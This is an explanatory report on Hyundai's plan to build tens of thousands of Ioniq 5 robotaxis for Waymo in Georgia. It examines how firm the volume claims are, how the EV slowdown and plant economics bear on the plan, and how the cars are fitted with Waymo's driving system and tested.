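# Hyundai's plan to build tens of thousands of robotaxis

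## What has Hyundai said it will build, and for whom?

Hyundai Motor Company, the South Korean carmaker, plans to build electric cars in the US state of Georgia for Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars. The model is the Ioniq 5, an SUV that Hyundai also sells to the public. On 17 September 2026, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, told an event in San Jose, California, that the company would build "tens of thousands" of these cars for Waymo, according to the news site InsideEVs. Popa (2026) repeats the remark in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* and gives Muñoz's reason, which is that the American market for electric cars has slowed and he sees robotaxis as the biggest new opportunity in it.

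The date and city match the HMG Tech Talent Forum, a Hyundai Motor Group event at the San Jose Convention Center. *현대차 CEO "美 시장 보호장치 없으면 유럽처럼 중국 전기차 밀려들 것"* (김, 2026), a report in the Korean technology paper ETNews, covers a different part of Muñoz's appearance there, his warning that Chinese electric cars would pour into the United States if it dropped its trade barriers. So the robotaxi figure came up in a wide-ranging conversation at a talent event. It was still news because Hyundai and Waymo had been partners since 2024 without disclosing how many cars they expected to build, according to a Chinese financial portal's account of the San Jose remarks, 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026).

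### Who builds the car and who drives it

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Robotaxis are Level 4 on the automated driving scale from the standards body SAE International, which means the system drives without human help, but only within a defined area and set of conditions, such as certain districts of one city. The driver assistance that carmakers sell to private buyers, often labeled Level 2+, steers and brakes while a human stays responsible for the car. Hyundai's personal cars will not get the more capable kind of driver assistance until 2028, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026).

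That is possible because Waymo, not Hyundai, supplies the self-driving system. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities at the time of Muñoz's statement. Its product is the Waymo Driver, a system of sensors, computers and software that it puts into vehicles other firms build. The Ioniq 5 will carry the sixth generation of the system.

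Hyundai assembles the base vehicle at Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant), near Savannah. Another company, Magna, then adds the self-driving equipment for Waymo, a step the industry calls upfitting. Waymo uses the finished car in its ride-hailing service, Waymo One.

Hyundai's staff have sometimes blurred this division. When the company flew a journalist to Savannah in April 2026, they first described the car as the first robotaxi that an established carmaker would produce completely. When questioned further, they explained Magna's part and put Hyundai's share of the build at about 90%. CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2026) does not make clear whether that is 90% of the parts, the labour or the cost. Either way, "building robotaxis" is a loose description of Hyundai's job, because the cars it prepares in Georgia become robotaxis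 only after they leave.

Hyundai calls this business a foundry, after the factories that make computer chips to other companies' designs. It aims to sell suitable cars to any self-driving company that wants them. Motional, a self-driving company that the Hyundai group controls, also uses the Ioniq 5.

### From "significant volume" to "tens of thousands"

On 4 October 2024, Waymo and Hyundai (2024) announced a "multi-year, strategic partnership" in almost identical statements. In the first phase, they would put the Waymo Driver into the Ioniq 5. Hyundai would assemble the cars at the Metaplant, with modifications for driverless use that included power doors and redundant hardware (backups that take over if a main system fails). Road tests would begin by late 2025, and Waymo's passengers would get the cars "in the years to follow".

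The two companies promised "significant volume over multiple years". Muñoz, then Hyundai's global chief operating officer and head of its North American business, said the team in Georgia was ready to allocate "a significant number of vehicles". Chang Song, who ran the group's advanced vehicle division, called the deal the first agreement of the new foundry business. These statements commit the companies to little, because a few thousand cars would have been significant beside Waymo's fleet at the time, and "over multiple years" has no end date.

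Hyundai mentioned the plan again in March 2025, as part of a $21 billion programme to invest in the United States. It appeared midway down the press release, after projects with the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the chip designer Nvidia, according to CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Launches IONIQ 5 Robotaxi Blitz While Elon Is Busy* (2025).

On 10 February 2026, Gasgoo, a news service that covers the Chinese car industry, reported that Hyundai was looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. This was the first figure to appear, and it came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, not from either company. Gasgoo's *Behind a Potential $2.5B Deal* multiplied the 50,000 cars by an estimated price of $50,000 each to get the $2.5 billion in its headline.

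Gasgoo described a deal that Hyundai hoped to win, writing of its "bid" and of a "potential" contract. A day later, Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* (2026) included the condition "if it goes through" at the top, but by the end it counted "the Hyundai IONIQ 5 deal" among the reasons to think that Waymo could no longer fail to grow. Within a week, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Looking to Buy 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis for $2.5 Billion* (2026) presented Waymo as the one seeking the deal. Both later articles trace back to Gasgoo's report, whose unnamed sources are still the only ones for the figure of 50,000.

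Gasgoo argued that the number was plausible because Waymo could need tens of thousands of cars by 2028 if it kept adding one or two cities a year. This is weak support because it concerns how many cars Waymo might want in total, not how many it had agreed to take from Hyundai. Gasgoo also badly underestimated the pace of expansion. Electrek noted that Waymo was by then planning to enter more than 20 new cities in 2026 alone, which would increase its need for cars.

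The price is even less certain. Gasgoo presented $50,000 as an estimate, and CleanTechnica understood it to exclude Waymo's sensors. CleanTechnica's writer doubted the figure because no version of the Ioniq 5 costs close to that much, even at retail. The objection has some merit, since a buyer of 50,000 cars would normally expect a discount. But Waymo's version adds backup systems and powered doors, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much these add to the price.

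Hyundai's officials then had three good opportunities to confirm a figure. At a conference in Washington in April, Muñoz predicted that people would see self-driving Ioniq 5s "throughout the U.S.", but The Korea Times (2026) reported no quantity with the remark. A writer on a press trip to Savannah that month wrote that the partnership "could see" Waymo buying 50,000 cars over the next few years, but did not attribute the number to anyone at Hyundai. CleanTechnica had already published the same number in February, so it may be a repeat of the Gasgoo figure.

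The third opportunity to give a number was the investor day of 26 August 2026. The number's absence is more telling here, because Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor Company Charts Profit-Driven Growth Roadmap at 2026 CEO Investor Day* (2026) sets out volume targets for almost everything the company makes. Hyundai wants to sell 5.55 million vehicles worldwide in 2030, 350,000 a year under its luxury brand Genesis, and 100,000 a year of its sporty N models. For the Waymo cars it gave a starting date, the fourth quarter of 2026, but no volume target. It said the cars would allow robotaxi services to expand internationally "as early as 2027". Three weeks later, in San Jose, Muñoz said "tens of thousands".

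Hyundai published a target for its N models and would presumably have liked to publish one for the robotaxis. It probably left one out because it had no figure it was free to state or sure enough to stand behind. That could have an innocent explanation, such as Waymo not wanting its growth plans in a supplier's investor material, or the volume depending on options that Waymo has yet to exercise.

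### Have deliveries begun?

The start date of the deliveries promised for the fourth quarter is slightly unclear. On 1 October 2026, the first day of that quarter, Muñoz spoke to a reporter from the Korean site iNews24 after presenting a new version of the Tucson SUV in New York. 최 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것"*, quotes him, in Korean, as saying that Hyundai had started delivering cars to Waymo "this quarter".

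On 17 November, Muñoz gave a different date. He said at a Semafor news event in the United States that Hyundai would start supplying Ioniq 5s to Waymo in December, as ETNews reported in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”* (김, 2026). He added that Hyundai would export cars as well as supply the American market, that the volume would be considerable, and that this was only the beginning.

The two statements cannot both be right if they concern the same cars. The discrepancy may be a translation error. "We start deliveries this quarter" would agree with everything else Hyundai has said, and in English it differs from "we started deliveries this quarter" by only two letters. Muñoz may also have meant test cars. The partners had planned to begin road tests by late 2025, so Waymo presumably had some Ioniq 5s well before October, and Popa describes the coming batch as the first that is not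 purely for testing. Or "delivery" may cover two events, the base vehicle leaving Georgia and the finished robotaxi leaving the Arizona plant where it receives Waymo's equipment.

The November version is more reliable because it is later and more specific. Also, if cars had been arriving since October, the chief executive would have had no reason to announce a December start. Popa wrote on 21 September that the first cars would arrive "this quarter", which was then still the third, but 金融界's article from the same day and Hyundai's own release both give the fourth quarter.

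The fourth-quarter deadline Hyundai gave investors has not passed, but the company had not visibly met it by the start of December. Muñoz's November remark appears to be the latest public statement on the Waymo cars. The robotaxi news in early December was about Motional. Nam (2026) reported on the 4th, in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, that Motional had just opened a driverless commercial service in the city.

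A two-month delay would matter little to a plan that runs for years. The episode is more useful for judging how reliable Muñoz's spoken remarks are, since the figure of "tens of thousands" comes from one of them.

### How firm is the promise?

Waymo and Hyundai have both announced that they are partners, that the car will be the Ioniq 5, and that it will be assembled in Georgia in "significant volume". Those points are as reliable as corporate announcements get. Song referred to an agreement in 2024, so one of some kind clearly exists.

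Hyundai is the only source for the fourth-quarter start and for international use from 2027. Both claims appear in its material for investors, which companies tend to word carefully. The trade publication WardsAuto repeated the promise of deliveries and the 2027 date, but not the quarter. Muñoz has said only that exports will happen. The August release names no country, and it isn't clear whether exported cars would be included in the tens of thousands or added to them.

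Muñoz is the only source for the figure "tens of thousands". As chief executive, he is in a position to know, and he would soon have to explain himself to shareholders if he had invented an order of that size. But he also has an electric car plant to fill and a new line of business to advertise. He said in San Jose that the robotaxi business was already profitable and that other self-driving companies had shown interest, both of which an executive seeking more customers would be likely to say.

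Waymo does not appear ever to have confirmed a number of Ioniq 5s, and its 2024 announcement gives none. The closest available figure covers Waymo's whole fleet and also comes from unnamed sources. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company plans to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this outside business hours, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026).

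That fleet plan, if it is accurate, is hard to reconcile with the February report. Even if Waymo retired every car it now has and bought only Ioniq 5s, it would be running only 20,000 of them at the end of 2027. It would then have to add 30,000 in 2028 to reach 50,000 by the end of that year. If "by 2028" meant before that year began, the two reports contradict each other. "Tens of thousands" with no date attached is consistent with the fleet plan.

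Muñoz gave no date, so his statement is compatible with very different production rates. "Tens of thousands" ordinarily means at least about 20,000, which would be 4,000 cars a year if spread over five years. The Gasgoo figure, delivered over 2027 and 2028, would be 25,000 a year, more than six times as many.

Hyundai and Waymo have not published their contract, a yearly schedule or a price. They also have not disclosed a maximum order, whether Waymo must buy a minimum number of cars, or what it would owe Hyundai if it stopped ordering. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has announced plans for up to 20,000 robotaxis from the electric carmaker Lucid and up to 50,000 from its competitor Rivian. According to WardsAuto, it is also investing $300 million in Lucid and as much as $1.25 billion in Rivian. Uber's maximums do not guarantee any purchases, but they give outsiders a figure to measure progress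 against. If Waymo took 5,000 Ioniq 5s and then stopped ordering, Muñoz's forecast would have failed, but Waymo would not have broken any public promise.

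## Why does slower demand for electric cars lead Hyundai to robotaxis?

Until 30 September 2025, the US government gave buyers of new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. Buyers hurried to use it before it ended, and bought 438,487 electric cars in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 20% more than in the previous record quarter, according to EnergyTech's *EV Sales Hit Quarterly Record in 3Q* (2025). More than a tenth of all new cars sold that quarter were electric.

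Electric-car sales fell sharply in October 2025, the first month without the credit, according to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Average Transaction Price Declines in October* (2025). A year later they had only partly recovered. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) reports sales of 262,649 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.4% of the market. That was 39.5% below the same quarter of 2025, but the comparison overstates the fall because many people bought early that summer, before the credit ended. Sales were up 6.1% from the second quarter of 2026.

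Tesla accounts for all of that improvement. It sold 144,094 cars in the third quarter, about 15% more than in the second, according to 金融界's *特斯拉2026年第三季度美国电动汽车销量达14.4万辆，超越其他品牌总和* (2026), which uses the same Cox data. All other brands together sold about 118,555, roughly 3% fewer than in the second quarter. So the non-Tesla part of the market, where Hyundai competes, was still shrinking a year after the credit ended.

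The second policy change affected carmakers more directly than buyers. Federal rules set an average fuel economy that a company's new cars have to reach. Electric cars raise the average, so a company could accept a poor margin on them to sell more petrol trucks. The Trump administration has loosened these rules, and Popa even describes them as gone. Kothari (2026), in *Used EVs Hit A Record Share Of Overall Used Car Sales*, blames the rollback and the end of the credit for weak sales of new electric cars. Either way, carmakers have less reason to push electric cars that earn them little.

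Americans are still interested in electric cars. They bought a record 47,862 used ones in September 2026, 21.2% more than a year earlier, while the average new one cost $55,842, according to Cox figures reported by Kothari. But many buyers of new cars have chosen hybrids, which have a petrol engine and a small battery. Conventional hybrids made up 16% of new light-vehicle sales in the third quarter of 2026 and battery-electric models 6%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026).

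### Write-downs and the alternative

Several of Hyundai's competitors responded with write-downs, lowering the value of factories, tools and other assets in their accounts because they expected to earn less from them. General Motors announced a charge of $1.6 billion in October 2025 and another of about $6 billion in January 2026. Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion in December 2025, and Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Chrysler, announced about €22 billion in February 2026. These sums are not directly comparable, because Ford's included the cost of cancelling models and leaving a battery venture, while Stellantis's included warranty costs that had little to do with electric cars.

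In San Jose, Muñoz said that rivals had written down their assets, but "we decided to make the most out of our assets", as Popa quotes him.

The contrast makes Hyundai look somewhat better than it should. A company can write down a factory and keep using it, and a factory that hasn't been written down isn't necessarily profitable. Hyundai has also done much of what its rivals did, changing its plans for Georgia to make more hybrids and fewer electric cars. The difference is that Hyundai has kept developing and building electric models. Olabisi Boyle, who runs product planning for Hyundai in North America, explained why in an interview for Kelley Blue Book's *While Some Pull Back from EVs, Hyundai Leans In*. Boyle argued that a company that stops and starts with each change of policy will not have cheap enough batteries or low enough costs when most buyers do want an electric car.

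That strategy requires buyers for electric cars in the meantime. Waymo is an obvious candidate because its interest in them doesn't depend on a tax credit.

### The plant in Georgia

Hyundai announced the Metaplant in 2022 as a factory that would make only electric cars. It produced its first car in October 2024, but the plan had changed by the time it officially opened in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Hyundai's plans for its new Georgia plant* (2025) describes an opening ceremony at which nobody said the word "electric". Muñoz told reporters there that Hyundai had once expected the world to go fully electric but soon realised the change would be slower, so it decided to build hybrids in Georgia too. He put the investment at $12.6 billion.

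Hyundai was already considering hybrids at the plant in March 2024 (Mollman, 2024, *Kia parent Hyundai mulls making hybrids at its EV 'metaplant' in Georgia*). Growth in electric sales had by then fallen short of expectations. The decision was therefore not a response to the end of the credit or to Donald Trump's return to office.

The Metaplant can currently make about 300,000 cars a year. This figure follows from two of Hyundai's statements. In September 2025, Hyundai (2025) told investors that the plant would reach 500,000 by 2028, after an expansion of 200,000 that would cost $2.7 billion. In August 2026, Hyundai Motor Group described those 200,000 as announced but "uninstalled". (The 2025 release also credits the plant with 500,000 "additional" units at one point, which is probably a slip.)

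Neither release gives the plant's actual output, so outsiders have to estimate its capacity utilisation, the share of possible output that it actually produces. Hyundai sold about 47,000 Ioniq 5s in the United States in 2025. If the Metaplant had built all of them, they would have used about 16% of its capacity. The true figure is higher because the plant also makes the larger Ioniq 9, and Hyundai is adding hybrids and models from its sister brand Kia. But Hyundai's electric cars still seem to use far less than the full capacity of a factory planned only for them.

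Hyundai's $2.7 billion expansion of the factory is for hybrids as well as electric cars. The company wants more than 80% of the cars it sells in the United States to be made there by 2030, which would also reduce its tariff bill. Its hybrid sales in the country rose 42% in the first eleven months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hyundai U.S. November Sales Fall 11%; Year-to-Date Sales Rise 2%* (2026). Hybrids may therefore fill the plant's spare capacity within a few years, and robotaxi orders are worth most to Hyundai before that happens.

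Hybrids can keep the assembly lines in Georgia busy, but their batteries are too small to do the same for the battery factory that Hyundai and the Korean company LG Energy Solution planned beside the car plant. The companies planned a capacity of 30 gigawatt-hours a year, enough by their estimate for about 300,000 electric cars. In September 2025, immigration agents raided the construction site and detained hundreds of workers, and Muñoz said the factory would open at least two to three months late. To keep a battery factory of this size busy, Hyundai needs to build fully electric cars, and robotaxis would count.

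### Why another 20,000 cars matter

A car factory has large fixed costs, so making more cars lowers the cost of each one. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet says that in car manufacturing, "low volume is the enemy". Hyundai has to pay for the buildings, the robots and much of the staff whether the lines run at full speed or half speed.

To use invented numbers, suppose a plant has fixed costs of $1.5 billion a year. If it makes 150,000 cars, the fixed cost per car is $10,000. If a fleet customer orders another 20,000, the same $1.5 billion is spread over 170,000 cars, and the fixed cost per car falls to about $8,800. The saving of nearly $1,200 applies to every car the plant makes, including those sold to ordinary buyers.

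The same logic can justify selling the extra cars for less than their full cost. Suppose the parts and additional labour for one car cost $30,000 and the fleet customer pays $35,000. With an $8,800 share of the fixed costs included, the car costs $38,800 and loses money. But the plant has to pay the fixed costs with or without the order. Each extra car contributes $5,000 towards them, so the order leaves the plant $100 million a year better off.

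This argument holds only if the capacity would otherwise sit idle. If Hyundai could use the same space on the line for a hybrid that contributes $7,000, building the robotaxi instead would lose it $2,000. The Metaplant can build both, so the case for robotaxis depends on how much hybrid demand is unmet and how much of the plant's equipment can be used only for electric cars.

A fleet order also helps a factory plan. Retail demand for electric cars jumped in the summer of 2025 and collapsed that autumn because of a tax deadline, and a carmaker can do little about such swings except change its prices or output. A fleet customer can agree to a delivery schedule months ahead. 金融界 makes this argument for Hyundai's investors, but notes that the volume depends on Waymo and other self-driving companies expanding as planned.

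Relying on one company, Waymo, is a serious risk because a safety recall, a refused permit or a change of preferred vehicle could halt its orders in a week. Households decide separately whether to buy a car, so they rarely all change their minds at once. Retail demand varies from month to month, but demand from a single fleet customer could hold up for years and then disappear. Hyundai could not simply send the unsold cars to dealers, since powered doors and backup braking systems add cost that few private buyers would want to pay for.

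Waymo may also be able to bargain hard, because other carmakers are trying to fill their electric-car factories with robotaxi orders too. Stellantis, Rivian and Lucid have all announced deals to supply robotaxis.

### How much of the plant would Waymo fill?

How much Waymo's order would help the factory depends on how quickly Hyundai builds the cars. The table gives three possible rates, the highest of which assumes the unconfirmed report of 50,000 cars by 2028 is correct. The last column adds the robotaxis to the 150,000 cars in the invented example above. All the percentages and costs are calculations, not company figures.

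| Robotaxis a year | Share of present capacity (300,000) | Share of planned capacity (500,000) | Fixed cost per car in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (20,000 over five years) | 1.3% | 0.8% | $9,740 |
| 10,000 (50,000 over five years) | 3.3% | 2.0% | $9,375 |
| 25,000 (50,000 over two years) | 8.3% | 5.0% | $8,570 |

Even the fastest schedule would leave more than nine-tenths of the Metaplant's capacity for other cars. The plant could build 600,000 cars over 2027 and 2028 at its present capacity, or 800,000 if the expansion were ready for all of 2028. The 50,000 robotaxis would be between 6% and 8% of that output.

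Hybrids are a much larger business. According to EconoTimes, they made up 29% of the 73,452 vehicles Hyundai sold in the United States in October 2026, or about 21,000. Waymo would need most of a year to take that many cars, even at the highest rate in the table.

The order looks big compared with Hyundai's electric sales, though. Another 25,000 Ioniq 5s a year would be more than half the number Americans bought in 2025, and would use about a twelfth of the planned battery factory's capacity. At that volume, robotaxis could make a real difference to the economics of the Ioniq 5 while barely changing those of the plant as a whole. At 4,000 a year, they would have little effect on either.

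### An older plan with a new reason

Muñoz has more than once described the robotaxis as a result of the slowdown. In New York on 1 October 2026, he told 최 that Hyundai knew the market had changed, wanted to respond by developing new business, and had "therefore" decided to take up robotaxis.

The idea that slower demand led Hyundai to robotaxis does not fit the dates very well. TechRadar's *Robotaxis are ramping up* reports that Hyundai had assigned its Singapore factory to produce an Ioniq 5 robotaxi before it signed anything with Waymo. The Waymo partnership dates from October 2024, almost a year before the US tax credit for electric cars ended and shortly before American electric sales set what was then a quarterly record. By 18 September 2025, while the credit was still in force, Hyundai had told investors that it had delivered prototypes for Waymo's road tests.

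Hyundai was worried about demand for electric cars before the credit ended. In March 2024, seven months before the Waymo announcement, it was already considering building hybrids in Georgia, and it may have seen the partnership as another form of insurance. But Hyundai did not describe the partnership that way at the time. At its investor days in 2025 and 2026, it listed the Waymo cars among its partnerships without connecting them to weak electric sales. Muñoz emphasized that connection a few weeks after the 2026 event.

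The Ioniq 5, the model Hyundai is selling to Waymo, is another difficulty for this explanation, because it has suffered less than most electric cars from any slowdown in demand. Hyundai Motor Group reported that the car's US sales rose 9% in the first half of 2026, even though buyers a year earlier could still claim the credit. It is also the most popular electric model in America outside Tesla's range, according to *Hyundai's $359 IONIQ 5 lease looks good* (Johnson, 2026).

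More recent figures are weaker but hard to interpret. Ioniq 5 sales were 4% lower in November 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai's US sales down 11% in November; Kia posts record sales* (2026). The decline is bad news because November 2025 was already a poor month for electric cars. But EconoTimes notes that November 2026 had three fewer selling days, which could account for a drop of around 10%, so sales per day probably rose.

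Hyundai has paid for this resilience with lower prices, however. It cut the list price of the 2026 Ioniq 5 by up to $9,800 when the credit ended. A year later it was offering 10% off the Ioniq 5 and Ioniq 9, or up to $7,000 in total savings, according to *Hyundai is offering a 10% discount on the IONIQ 5* (Johnson, 2026). That is nearly the value of the old credit, but Hyundai now bears the cost. Demand is therefore weak in the sense that Hyundai can't sell as many electric cars as it would like at the prices it would like, though Ioniq 5s aren't piling up unsold.

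On this evidence, the slowdown did not lead Hyundai to robotaxis, because the company already had the car, the factory and the customer when the credit ended. The slowdown probably made a large order from Waymo more attractive to Hyundai, since each retail sale requires a discount and the plant has spare capacity for electric cars. It may also have made Hyundai more willing to promise high volumes or accept a lower price for them, but it gave Waymo no additional reason to buy.

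## How does an Ioniq 5 become a robotaxi?

Hyundai assembles Waymo's Ioniq 5s at the Metaplant with parts that an ordinary Ioniq 5 lacks, and a plant in Mesa, Arizona, near Phoenix, then installs the Waymo Driver. Waymo also has to show that its system can drive this model safely with nobody at the wheel, and it was still working on that in the second half of 2026.

### What Hyundai changes in Georgia

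The redundant hardware that Waymo and Hyundai announced in 2024 covers steering and braking, according to Popa. The only other change the companies named was the power doors. Neither seems to have published a fuller list, but it is possible to work out much of what a driverless car needs.

In an ordinary car, an electric motor helps the driver turn the front wheels. If it fails, the steering becomes heavy, but the driver can still force the wheel round. The driver can also slow the car by pushing hard on the brake pedal if the power assistance fails. A computer can steer only through the motor, so one failure on a bend could leave a robotaxi with no steering. A second motor, or a second set of electronics for the same motor, keeps the car under control long enough to pull over. Level 4 automation requires this kind of backup because the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human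 help.

A backup motor is useless if the same fault cuts power to both it and the main motor. The Ioniq 5's high-voltage main battery drives the wheels, but the steering, brakes and computers normally run on a separate low-voltage supply. A driverless car therefore needs two low-voltage supplies, isolated so that a short circuit in one does not drain the other. Each supply also needs its own cables, preferably along a separate route, so that damage in one place does not disable both.

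Waymo's equipment needs its own wiring to power the sensors, carry their data to a computer, and let that computer command Hyundai's steering and brakes and check that they have responded. The sensors also need rigid mounts, because a bracket that shifts spoils the measurements. Adding the wiring and mounts during assembly is easier than cutting into a finished car. In February, Waymo (2026) said it works with carmakers to make base vehicles "Waymo Driver ready", though it did not list the cables and brackets.

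The doors are powered so that the car can close one that a passenger has left open. A taxi driver can get out and shut it, but a robotaxi without powered doors would have to wait, perhaps in a traffic lane, for somebody else to do it. The motor has to stop if the door meets a hand or a coat, and because the Ioniq 5's doors are hinged, the system also has to avoid opening one in front of a cyclist.

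### How complete is the car when it leaves Georgia?

Press accounts disagree about when Waymo's system is installed. According to 界面's *现代汽车与Waymo合作，将于今年第四季度交付IONIQ 5机器人出租车* (2026), Hyundai will deliver cars with the system already aboard, and Electrek described Hyundai as supplying "autonomous vehicles". But Dnistran (2024), in *The Hyundai Ioniq 5 Will Join Waymo's Driverless Taxi Fleet*, and Levin (2025), in *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing*, report that the system is installed after the car leaves the Georgia production line.

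Dnistran and Levin are right about the order of the work, because Waymo and Hyundai's own staff have both described it the same way. The car leaves Georgia as an electric car that a person can drive, with backup systems but without the sensors and computers it needs to drive itself. Any delivery figures Hyundai publishes will therefore count cars that are not yet robotaxis.

Hyundai's head of driver assistance and autonomous driving estimated that the company does 90% of the build, CleanTechnica reported. That figure is unlikely to refer to cost and makes more sense as a share of the parts or the assembly work. If Magna's stage accounted for a tenth of the cost, it would add only about $5,600 to a $50,000 base vehicle. The same Waymo system goes into the Ojai, a purpose-built van with a body made by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and Popa cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $125,000 for a finished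 one. If the additions cost only $5,600 there too, the van without them would have to cost nearly $120,000.

### What Waymo adds

The sixth-generation Waymo Driver has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). Their fields of view overlap around the whole vehicle and reach up to 500 metres. (CleanTechnica's description of the Ioniq 5 also mentions ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers. Waymo's own list has none, so this is probably a mistake.)

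Cameras capture the colour and lettering the system needs to read traffic lights and signs, but they depend on light and give distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture by day or night, as Waymo explains. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it also tracks how fast objects are moving and works well in rain and snow. The microphones around the roof dome pick up railway crossings and sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

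Waymo uses several kinds of sensor because they tend to fail in different conditions. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting lidar, and heavy snow affects radar much less than it does cameras. The sensors also improve each other's results. Short-range lidars add accurate distances to the camera images, which matters most when a pedestrian or cyclist is very close to the car.

The fifth-generation system, on Waymo's Jaguar I-Paces, had 29 cameras and five lidars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the new system has 42% fewer sensors overall. That figure is correct only if the older system also had six radars, for a total of 40 sensors compared with 23 now. In that case, 16 of the 17 sensors Waymo removed were cameras.

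Waymo could remove so many because the new cameras' 17-megapixel resolution lets each one cover a wider area without losing detail. Fewer sensors mean fewer parts to buy, fit and align. But each remaining camera covers more of the view, so a dirty lens matters more. The cameras have built-in cleaning systems, which Waymo can change for cars in colder places.

The computers are changing too. Waymo has designed a chip that was in production for its newest robotaxis by August (Vimal, 2026, *Waymo develops custom chip for latest robotaxi generation*). On 2 December, Vimal reported that Waymo would also use embedded computing technology from the chipmaker AMD (2026, *Waymo signs multiyear AMD deal for autonomous driving compute*). Ioniq 5s built late in the programme may therefore have different computers from those built first.

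Much of what Waymo's software has learned applies to any vehicle. A child running after a ball looks much the same from a Jaguar as from a Hyundai. Waymo trains its models on data from its whole fleet, including cars with older hardware, and says this greatly reduces the miles of driving needed to develop each new generation.

The Ioniq 5's shape determines where the sensors can go and which areas the bodywork hides from them. The software also has to allow for the car's length, its turning circle and how quickly it stops, so Waymo rearranges the sensors and adapts the software for each model. Waymo has already used its sixth-generation system without drivers on the Ojai, so problems that appear only on the Ioniq 5 are more likely to involve the car, or the connection between Hyundai's and Waymo's equipment, than the Waymo Driver in general.

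### Fitting the system in Arizona

Waymo runs the Mesa plant with Magna, a Canadian company that makes car parts and assembles vehicles for other firms. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) gives the plant's size as 239,000 square feet, or about 22,000 square metres. Waymo first used the plant to equip Jaguars, but designed it to handle other models as well.

Workers there add a large sensor unit to the Ioniq 5's roof and smaller sensors to its bumpers. Once the computers are installed, the sensors need calibration, which means measuring exactly where each one sits and which way it points. If a sensor pointed one degree to the side and the software did not correct for it, a pedestrian 100 metres away would appear about 1.7 metres from their true position, which could make someone on the pavement appear to be in the road. At 500 metres the error would be almost nine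 metres.

The plant then checks the whole system before the car enters service. By May 2025, Waymo had shortened this stage so much that a Jaguar for its Phoenix fleet could drive itself out of the factory and pick up a member of the public less than 30 minutes later. Jaguars for other cities could enter service within hours of reaching their depot. Waymo had already been using the Jaguar without drivers for years, and a new Ioniq 5 can't enter service that quickly until Waymo has approved the model.

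Waymo's target is for the plant to be able to build "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year at full capacity. In 2025 the company still planned to add an automated assembly line "over time", and in February 2026 it said it was only beginning to scale meaningfully towards that capacity.

### Testing before the first passenger

Waymo introduces a new model in stages, and it had publicly confirmed two of them for the Ioniq 5 by early December 2026.

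| Stage | Status for Waymo's Ioniq 5 |
|---|---|
| A person drives a car fitted with the Waymo Driver | Began on 11 November 2025 in San Francisco |
| The Waymo Driver drives, with a specialist aboard | Announced on 8 July 2026 |
| The car drives with nobody at the wheel | Not announced |
| Employees take driverless rides | Not announced |
| The public takes driverless rides | Not announced |

The November start, reported by Levin, met the partners' promise to begin road tests by late 2025. While a person drives, Waymo can collect data from the sensors in their new positions and compare the software's planned actions with the driver's. Almost eight months later, Waymo said that a "growing fleet" of Ioniq 5s had begun to drive autonomously. At this stage, a specialist stays in the car to take over if necessary, while Waymo gathers evidence on whether the car is ready to drive without one.

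The driverless Ioniq 5s already carrying passengers in Las Vegas are Motional's, and they use a different self-driving system.

The Ojai gives some idea of how long the remaining stages could take. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it was starting driverless operations with the van, at first for employees and their guests. On 19 August, it opened the van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). If driverless tests of the Ioniq 5 began in January 2027 and took as long, the car would be open to all riders in those cities in about July.

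It could happen sooner, because the Ojai was also the first vehicle to use the sixth-generation system without a driver. Waymo can move quickly when it knows the equipment. On 8 July it was still preparing to send cars out without specialists on board in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by 21 September it was carrying public passengers in all three. But Waymo already used that system elsewhere, and launching it in a new city is an easier test than introducing a new vehicle.

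The cars Muñoz promised for December will therefore probably arrive before Waymo is ready to use them as ordinary robotaxis. Until then, Waymo could add some to its test fleet and use others to practise assembly in Mesa.

### Is it a good taxi?

The Ioniq 5's clearest advantage is fast charging. Its system runs at about 800 volts, roughly twice the voltage in many electric cars. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so doubling the voltage delivers the same power with half the current. Halving the current cuts the heat in a cable to about a quarter, because heat rises with the square of the current. The car can therefore accept more power without overheating its wiring. Hyundai has advertised that a sufficiently powerful charger can take the battery from 10% to 80% in about 18 minutes.

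A robotaxi that charges twice a day would gain 44 minutes, or 3% of the day, if each session took 18 minutes instead of 40. In a fleet of 20,000, that would be equivalent to about 600 extra cars. Waymo would gain less if its depots had slower chargers, or if the cars charged mostly at night, when few people want rides.

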